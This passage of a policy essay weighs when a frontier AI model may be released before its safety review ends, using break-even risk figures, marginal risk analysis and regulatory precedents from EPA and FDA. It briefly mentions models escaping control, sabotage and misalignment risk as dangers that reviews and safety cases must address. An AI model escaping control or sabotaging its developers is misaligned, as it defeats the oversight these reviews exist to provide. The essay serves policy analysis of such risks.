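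The objections to early release lower the limit. Suppose customer pressure led officials to carry out the withdrawal only half the time. They would then avert only a quarter of the harm on average, and the limit would fall from 3% to 2%. If withdrawal were impossible and the public gave double weight to harm suffered by people who never agreed to the risk, the limit would be 0.75%.

Developers can easily overstate b, which is the model's improvement over what people can already use, not its whole value. A model that is slightly better than last month's may be very profitable for its developer and still have a small b.

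### When nobody knows p

Suppose half of the experts think p is 0.5% and half think it is 5%. An official who trusts both groups equally should use the average, 2.75%, and wait rather than release the model immediately. If a two-week test could settle the disagreement, it would be better to run the test and release the model for the remaining two and a half months only if the lower figure proved correct. That release would gain $25 million, less $10 million in expected harm, for a net gain of $15 million. Because the lower figure has a 50% chance of being correct, this plan is worth $7.5 million on average, while waiting for the full review is worth nothing and immediate release loses $25 million.

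For the most serious dangers, no such test may exist. Westover (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects reviews to rest on unprincipled judgments made under great pressure to continue. Companies would then go on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Westover also thinks reviews might hold models back for too long, and would rather limit AI research directly, for example by banning the use of recent models in that research.

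A rough estimate of p is less useful when the possible harm is larger. For a catastrophe costing $200 billion, the limit in the example would be 0.015%. Anthropic has rated the misalignment risk of several models as "very low", which could mean 1%, too high to allow the product under that limit, or 0.01%, low enough to allow it.

### When the review has no end

A longer review strengthens the case for release if the harm stays at $2 billion however long people use the model. Increasing T from three months to two years then raises the limit from 1.5% to 12%. A fixed H may be roughly right for a one-time loss, such as the theft of the model's weights. If harm builds up with use, as it might with fraud, H grows along with T. A dangerous model that does $2 billion of harm in three months does about $667 million a month, and the limit stays at 1.5% however long the review lasts.

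A regulator that lets a review drag on weakens its case for keeping the product off the market if the danger is a one-time loss, but not if the danger accumulates.

The benefit can't grow forever either, because a newer model will probably replace this one within a year or two. If the review is unlikely to finish before then, releasing the model "until the verdict" means releasing it for its whole useful life. An official should therefore compare releasing the model with never allowing it.

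### How the rule changes the wait

The calculation so far treats T as fixed, but a developer has more reason to finish a review quickly if it can't sell the model until the review ends. A developer that controls the evidence can usually find reasons to run another round of tests or to skip it.

Suppose p is 1% and harm builds up at $667 million a month. Over a year, counting the months after the verdict, the expected results are as follows:

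| Rule | Time until the verdict | Net benefit to the public over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Default permission | 3 months | $99 million |
| Default prohibition | 3 months | $89 million |
| Default permission | 12 months | $40 million |
| Default prohibition | 12 months | $0 |

If the review takes three months under either rule, permission is slightly better. But if permission leads the developer to stretch the review to a year, prohibition with a quick review is more than twice as good. For permission to be better despite that delay, p would have to be below about 0.4%, rather than 1.5%.

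The comparison reverses if the regulator causes the delay. A prohibition that lasts all year because the agency is slow gives the public nothing, so in this example it is better to allow the product during the review, even if the review is slow.

Regulators who want to avoid blame will tend to ask for more evidence than the public interest requires. When they approve a dangerous drug, people can often identify the victims and the official who signed, but hardly anyone knows who would have lived if a good drug had been approved sooner. Families could name the children whom thalidomide injured, while Wardell could only estimate the deaths linked to the delay in approving nitrazepam.

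AI regulators may not behave this way, because governments also fear falling behind other countries. Inside a company, the imbalance usually runs the other way. Executives see lost sales every week, while the harm from a dangerous model may come later and fall on strangers. This is a good reason not to let a developer set its own default, even if its staff are honest.

It also suggests that whoever can shorten a delay should bear its consequences. A developer that has not run the necessary tests should usually have to wait. If it has supplied everything and the regulator has made no progress for a year, the case for some kind of limited release is much stronger.

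### If one developer waits and the others do not

A drug company waiting for approval need not worry that a rival will sell a more dangerous version in the meantime, because the rival needs approval too. AI developers in most places lack this assurance. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for no longer promising to pause alone. In its policy, it argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

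Some evidence suggests that a delay by one company gains little time. The AI Futures Project modeled Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. By contrast, waiting 60 to 90 days before letting any improved model help with AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. These forecasts come from a group that favors a much longer pause, and they concern training and research, not sales.

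Anthropic's argument leads to what it calls marginal risk analysis, which judges a model by how much it adds to the risks that other companies' models "unavoidably" pose. Only the extra harm then counts in the break-even calculation. If 90% of the harm would happen anyway because criminals could use a rival's model, H falls from $2 billion to $200 million and the limit rises from 1.5% to 15%.

But if the rival's model is that similar, customers can use it too. If they can get 90% of the benefit elsewhere, b falls from $10 million to $1 million a month, and the limit goes back to 1.5%. A developer that discounts the harm because of its competitors, but still counts the full benefit, makes its release look ten times safer than it is.

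Marginal risk is the right measure when a close substitute is already on sale and the danger is misuse, because a criminal who can't use one model will use the other. Marginal risk is much less suitable when the danger comes from the model itself. If two companies each run a model that has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and neither company can excuse its own 1% by pointing to the other. Whether the rival model already exists also matters, because a company that expects a competitor to release something dangerous next year might be wrong, and its own release might persuade the competitor to hurry.

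Amodei accepts part of this. In his November essay, he acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading company can pull others toward better practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but replies that Anthropic is running two races, one toward better safety and one toward superintelligence, and that its rivals join both. If so, some of the risk from other companies' models is avoidable, because Anthropic helps to create it.

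### What happens if everyone reasons this way

Suppose five developers have equivalent models, and p is 5%. If the models are dangerous, selling even one would cause the full $2 billion of harm. The public gains $30 million from having one model during the review, and almost nothing more from having all five. The expected harm is $100 million, so releasing any of them costs the public $70 million on balance.

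If four developers have already released their models, a fifth release adds almost no harm. When all five models are on sale, each developer can truthfully say this of its own. The public is $70 million worse off, and by this measure no developer is responsible for the loss. But if none of them had released a model, the first to do so would be responsible for all of it. Marginal analysis can therefore justify release or restraint, depending on what each developer expects the others to do.

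Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which everyone may be safer slowing down together, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company would go ahead even if it knew that the others would wait. Companies that care enough about the public harm would wait if they were sure the others would too, so better information about competitors might be enough to persuade them. Companies that see a rival's pause as a chance to overtake it would have to be forced to wait.

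Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model over its threshold for automated AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to match their overall efforts to reduce risk, and to delay until it has matched them.

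These promises address the problem directly, but they have the same weakness as OpenAI's rule on long-range autonomy. The duty begins only once Anthropic has the evidence. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a promise applies, and when it can't tell, it may go ahead. But it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and its pause on new releases in November suggests that it meant this.

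### Which models could go first

Halden, the hypothetical company, plans to launch on March 1, four weeks before its outside testers finish. It should probably wait. The public would lose only about one month of benefit. With the figures above, and a one-time harm that could occur soon after launch, the limit is 10/2,000, or 0.5%. It is hard to be 99.5% sure that a model is safe when it has already broken into three of ten well-defended systems. Halden could also give the model to vetted security teams in March, which would provide some of the benefit in the meantime.

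The answer might be different if Halden had made a small update to a model already on sale and the only remaining doubt was whether the update was more likely to write fraudulent emails. Halden could check its logs for such emails and restore the old version within hours, and criminals could already get similar help elsewhere. If the update also fixed a serious flaw in the old version, or if the testers had all the evidence and could not say when they would reach a verdict, waiting could easily do more harm than releasing the update.

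A model with published weights needs much stronger evidence of safety than either of these, because Halden could never take it back. So does a model that might help someone make a pathogen, since one misuse could cause a disaster and the victims would mostly be strangers. A large benefit that people can't get elsewhere, such as treatments for a fatal disease, is a good reason to accept more risk. But Halden could usually provide much of that benefit by giving the model to medical researchers without selling it to the public.

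## Which rules bring a deferred decision to an end?

If Halden gives its model to vetted security teams in March, somebody still has to finish the review. Lawmakers, courts and safety engineers have tried at least six ways to get such reviews finished, most of which come from fields other than AI.

### A strict rule that waits for a missed date

The US hazardous waste law of 1976 gave EPA deadlines but no penalty for missing them, and EPA missed them. In *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, Congress added what lawyers call a hammer to some deadlines by writing the rule that would apply if EPA had not produced its own in time.

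Congress wrote requirements for businesses that produce small quantities of hazardous waste, to take effect if EPA had not issued its own rules by March 31, 1986. EPA published its rules on March 24. Congress also set a ban on burying untreated solvents and dioxins to begin on November 8, 1986, unless EPA had issued treatment standards by then. EPA issued them on November 7.

Companies that produced waste had a strong reason to want EPA to finish its standards, because a total ban would have hurt them more than almost any standard the agency was likely to write. Under an ordinary deadline, they would have gained from every month of delay.

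A softer hammer worked less well. Congress divided hundreds of other wastes into three groups. If EPA missed the date for either of the first two, companies could keep burying the waste under certain conditions until May 1990, when a full ban would apply. EPA left many wastes to this softer rule and finished only when the ban was due. It published the last large set of standards on June 1, 1990, according to *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, an article about the lawsuit that followed. In 1992, a court struck down some of the standards, partly because they let companies dilute certain wastes instead of treating them properly.

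A hammer requires legislators to do some of the regulator's job. Mugdan and Adler recognized this in the subtitle of *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, "Congress as a Regulatory Agency". Congress could not write good technical standards for AI, but a fallback rule can be crude. Suppose a regulator had until June 30 to decide how many break-ins put a model over the threshold for cyberattacks, and a single break-in would be enough if the regulator missed that date. Halden's model, with three break-ins, would then be limited to vetted customers until the regulator chose a number. Halden and its competitors would probably start asking Congress to give the regulator more staff.

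Making companies wait for a late decision does not always pressure an agency enough to decide on time. Companies have had to wait for late EPA decisions since the 2016 chemical reform, and EPA still misses its deadlines. Officials must also be willing to let the consequence of a missed deadline take effect. If it would switch off a model that hospitals rely on, Congress would probably move the deadline.

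### Permission that really lapses

FDA could extend its temporary permissions for colors, and the European Commission could extend its own for pesticides. Both did so for years. In 2022, Congress gave FDA no power to extend temporary permissions for synthetic nicotine.

Since 2009, US law has required a company to get FDA's authorization before selling a new tobacco product. Some e-cigarette makers said the law did not cover their products because they made the nicotine without tobacco. Congress extended the law to these products, with a short transition. Products on sale when the change took effect on April 14, 2022 could stay on the market until May 14. If the company applied for authorization by then, it could keep selling until July 13. After that, it was illegal to sell a product even if its application was still pending.

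A trade association asked FDA to let products with pending applications stay on the market. FDA refused in February 2023, saying it lacked the authority, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit. The permission therefore ended on time, at least formally.

But the deferral ended without a decision. The law gives FDA 180 days to decide on an application, but companies could stay on the market for only about 60 days after the application deadline. A lapse like this protects the public only if someone removes the products, which is difficult when thousands of shops sell them.

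A permission that lapses would be easier to enforce against an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers than against one with published weights. The permission also has to last long enough for the missing work to be done. Halden's testers need ten weeks, so a six-month permission would leave time to repeat a test if its results were unclear.

Renewal should depend on new evidence, and a request for more time should not count. Halden might have to submit the finished outside tests and a record of attempted misuse. If the regulator had caused the delay, it could renew the permission for vetted customers only, which would spare Halden a complete shutdown without giving it another six months of unrestricted sales.

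### Suing over the delay

US courts can order an agency to act if it has "unreasonably delayed" a decision. They usually judge this with a test from a 1984 case, Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC, known as TRAC. Consumer groups complained that the Federal Communications Commission had spent about five years without deciding whether AT&T owed its customers refunds. The D.C. Circuit set out six considerations:

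- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- If Congress has set a timetable, it may show how long is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in purely economic matters.
- The court should consider whether speeding up one decision would hold up more important work.
- It should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
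- A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency acted in good faith.

The court kept the case open and required progress reports instead of ordering the commission to decide at once. Judges are often reluctant to order faster action, because an agency with a fixed staff can speed up one case only by delaying others.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups got around this difficulty in their case against FDA by challenging its decision to delay, rather than arguing only that it was slow. In 2016, FDA had extended the tobacco law to about 25,000 products, including e-cigarettes. It gave companies two years to apply for authorization and allowed their products another year on the market while it reviewed the applications. In August 2017, it moved the deadline for e-cigarette applications to 2022 and said that products already on sale could stay on the market until it reached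 a decision, however long that took. Over the next year, e-cigarette use among high school students rose by 78%.

Judge Paul Grimm struck down the 2017 policy in May 2019. FDA Law Blog's *Holidays and Red Herrings* quotes his complaint that FDA was giving manufacturers "a holiday from meeting the obligations of the law". He then had to choose a deadline for companies to apply. The health groups wanted four months. FDA suggested ten, warning that the shorter deadline could clear the market abruptly and send former smokers back to cigarettes.

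In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2019), Judge Grimm of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland accepted FDA's dates, which let companies that applied within ten months keep selling their products for up to one year while FDA reviewed them. He thought that without a deadline the industry would use every delaying tactic it could. He saw no need to make FDA report on its progress.

### What happened after the e-cigarette deadline

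The deadline, which the court later moved to September 9, 2020, got the companies to file. Grimm had found that they were filing at a "shockingly low rate", but they then submitted applications for more than 6.5 million products.

FDA was slower. When the year was up, FDA (2021) reported that it had acted on about 93% of the applications and had denied more than 946,000 flavored products. But it had put off its decision on Juul, which had about 40% of the market, according to Michigan Public's *The FDA Postpones A Long-Awaited Decision On Juul's Vaping Products* (2021). An agency can act on most of its applications and still leave the most important products undecided.

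The health groups went back to court, and in April 2022 Grimm ordered FDA to report every 90 days on the leading brands. The reports made further delays visible but did not prevent them. FDA had expected to finish by June 2023, then moved the date to December (CSP Daily News, 2023) and later to June 2024. FDA said in its *Defendants' Status Report and Motion for Relief Under Rule 60(b)* (2024) that it had acted on 185 of 186 applications by July 22, 2024. It attributed the last one's delay to a major amendment the company had submitted late.

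That was almost three years after the one-year permission ended. In the meantime, FDA took little enforcement action against the products. In 2022, it did not dispute that it had taken none against any product still awaiting a decision.

More than 6,000 types of e-cigarette were on sale in the United States in June 2024, according to GAO (2026). FDA had authorized 39, according to a GAO podcast from March 2026. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids estimated that unauthorized products made up nearly 70% of e-cigarette sales in August 2025. Many of these were new products whose makers had never applied for authorization, so the figures reflect weak enforcement as well as slow review. The court's deadline may still have helped reduce the number of young people using e-cigarettes, which fell from 5.4 million in 2019 to 2.1 million in 2023, though FDA also cracked down on flavored cartridges during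 that time.

In May 2026, FDA announced that it would generally not prioritize enforcement against certain e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches while their applications were pending. It set no end date. Health groups sued again that July, as reported in Reuters' *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products* (2026), over much the same issue as in the first ruling seven years earlier. The case was still open around the start of October, when a maker of flavored liquids sought to help defend the policy, according to Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*.

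Companies can also sue over delay, but they want a different remedy. In Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), two subsidiaries of the tobacco company Altria, along with retailers, allege that FDA has never complied with its 180-day deadline and that some of their applications have waited more than six years. FDA starts counting the 180 days only when it has all the information it considers necessary, so it largely controls when the deadline falls. The companies want the court to stop FDA from enforcing the law against their products that have waited more than 180 days, which would in effect let them sell those products because FDA missed its deadline.

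Courts can also overturn quick decisions. In August 2026, an appeals court overturned FDA denials covering more than 1.2 million flavored vape products, according to Anderson (2026), in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*, the court found that FDA had denied so many products on the same grounds that it had in effect made a new rule, and should have asked for public comment first. Applying one standard to so many applications is probably the only way to decide them on time, but the agency has to adopt the standard properly before it starts.

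Lawsuits have serious limits for AI. A court can enforce a duty to decide only if a law creates one, and no federal law requires a US agency to make a safety determination for a frontier model. Lawsuits are also slow: more than six years passed between the health groups' first suit and FDA's decision on the 185th application, and most AI models become obsolete much sooner. As the triclosan suit showed, plaintiffs must also show that the delay affects them personally. A suit would be more useful against a general policy of not reviewing models than against a delay in reviewing a single one.

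### Paying for faster reviews

Since 1992, drug companies have paid FDA fees to review their applications, and FDA has used the money to hire reviewers. In return, FDA aims to decide on 90% of new drugs by a deadline, which in 2008 was ten months for most drugs and six for priority ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If FDA misses the deadline, the company still can't start selling the drug. FDA can also meet the deadline without approving the drug, by telling the company that its application isn't good enough yet.

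The deadlines seem to have made safety problems after approval more likely. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They found that approvals clustered just before the deadline. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those two months, and the odds of a later "black box" warning, FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

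Few drugs are ever withdrawn for safety reasons, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with plausible values from 1.3 to about 28. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, which would put more of them close to the deadline. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, and many of those were probably difficult cases too.

FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support its conclusion. Carpenter and his coauthors defended the main finding. In a further study in 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. They suggested that deadlines may cut short the discussions at the end of a review. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, but a reviewer with a week left could plausibly settle some doubts too quickly.

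Fees could probably pay for AI testing. Khan estimated that the draft Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year in funding for CAISI. If developers submitted 28 models a year and covered the full amount, the fee would be about $3.6 million per model, which is less than 1% of annual revenue for a $500 million-a-year company. But there are only about five frontier developers, so the regulator would get much of its budget from each company it judged. Congress could reduce the risk of influence by setting the fees in law and requiring developers to pay whatever the result.

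An AI regulator under a deadline should be free to answer that the evidence is insufficient, and that answer should not allow a release. Otherwise the regulator would face the most pressure to approve when it knew the least. The time-limited extension proposed for CAISI could also help if the tester used it to run a particular test.

### Making the developer argue for safety

Rules can also require a developer to present a safety case for its model before release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the three parts of a safety case: a claim that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use, evidence consisting of test results and other facts, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

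British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The paper recommends that AI developers learn from the industries that have used safety cases longest. Engineers in those industries often draw the argument as a diagram, state how confident they are in each part, and update the case for as long as the system is in use.

Halden might claim that its model, if sold to the public with a filter against hacking requests, will not make serious cyberattacks much easier. It could divide this into smaller claims, for example that criminals can't get around the filter and that the model is of little use against well-defended systems. Its evidence for the second claim would be that the model broke into three of ten such systems, but Halden has no argument for why three is few enough. The safety case makes this gap obvious to a reviewer,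 which a table of scores in a system card might not, but it doesn't supply the missing argument.

The outcome depends on who has to accept the safety case. In British waters, a company may not operate an offshore oil platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, so the company has to fill any gap the regulator finds before starting. AI developers face no such rule. Nobody outside Anthropic had to accept its argument about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 before the model launched. The EU's Code of Practice requires a detailed justification, but the AI Office does not have to approve the justification.

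A reviewer who finds a safety case incomplete may still be able to approve the model for a narrower use. A safety case covers a particular use, so Halden's evidence might be enough for 50 vetted security companies even if it is not enough for the public. Halden could start with those companies while it worked on the missing part of the case.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Something similar could easily happen at an AI company with a launch date to meet, and Westover's fear that reviews would give companies a stamp of approval applies here. A regulator needs reviewers who can find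 the weak step in an argument and have the authority to stop the release when they do.

### Widening access one decision at a time

Under staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and needs a new decision before each expansion. Drug companies already test drugs this way, on small groups of people before larger ones. For AI, the stages might be monitored use by staff, then vetted customers, then the public, and finally publication of the weights. If nobody makes a decision, the model stays at its current stage.

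OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to write fake news. It published four versions of increasing size over nine months, and released the largest after saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI made every decision itself, and other researchers had published their own copy of the largest model more than two months earlier. That copy made waiting much less useful, which is a problem for any staged release if competitors don't follow the same stages.

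The stages are meaningful only if the regulator defines them by who can use the model rather than by a label such as Google's "experimental". A limit on the number of customers would also stop a developer from staying at the second stage indefinitely while adding thousands of "vetted" customers.

Each stage should also provide evidence that matters for the next. Vetted security companies can show Halden how well its model works on real networks and whether it ever exceeds its instructions. They can't show how criminals would misuse it, so Halden would need to pay outsiders to attack its filters before releasing the model to the public.

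Staged release gives the developer some income during the review. The developer therefore has less reason to hurry than under a complete ban, but much more than if it could already sell to everyone.

### Who pays, and what each rule needs

The six approaches differ in who bears the cost while a decision is late and in how much they ask of the regulator.

| Approach | Who bears the cost of delay | Staff | Measurement |
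|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule after a missed date | The public before the date, companies after it | Enough to write the proper rule and enforce the fallback | Little for the fallback, more for the proper rule |
| Permission that lapses | The public until it lapses, then the company | Enough to judge renewals and remove products | New evidence for each renewal |
| Lawsuit over delay | The public if the product is on sale, the company if it isn't | Lawyers and judges, plus agency staff moved from other work | Little to win the case, but no less for the decision itself |
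| Fees and review deadlines | The company while it waits, the public if the review is rushed | Many reviewers, paid for by companies | Tests that reviewers can finish in time |
| Safety case | The developer, if someone else must accept the case | A few experts who can find gaps in an argument | An agreed way to get from test results to a claim |
| Staged release | The developer, which sells less, and the early users, who take the first risks | Reviewers for every stage and people to monitor use | Evidence from each stage that bears on the next |

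Money and deadlines help most when a test is unfinished. They help much less when nobody knows how to measure the danger, as with long-range autonomy. A strict fallback, a safety case or a limited stage is then more useful, because each can specify what a developer may do while the answer is unknown. Several of these rules also work well together. For example, a regulator could limit Halden's model to vetted customers under a permission that lapses after six months, and require an accepted safety case before the model goes on general sale.

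### Does approval suit AI at all?

Daniel Carpenter, who led the 2008 drug study, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple version of FDA-style approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly. Under approval regulation, a government grants a license partly on the basis of required experiments.

One difficulty is defining the product, because a developer can change a model every few weeks and a customer can give it new tools or combine it with other software. It isn't obvious which changes should need a new approval. Another difficulty is that nobody can list all the ways a model might cause harm, let alone estimate the probability of each.

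Carpenter and Ezell also pointed out that harm from AI may spread far beyond the user, and that responsibility is divided among many companies. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product. An approval that covers only the first company could miss a danger the third creates.

These are good reasons not to treat a single approval as permanent. They are weaker objections to staged release and lapsing permissions, which assume the first decision may be wrong. Any approach that judges individual models would still require a regulator to determine which changes need a new decision.

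Carpenter and Ezell hoped that regulators could learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better testing methods before relying on approval. That is sensible, but waiting makes the eventual review harder if the number of products keeps growing. When FDA finally received the e-cigarette applications in 2020, it had to review millions of products at once, and many already had customers addicted to nicotine.
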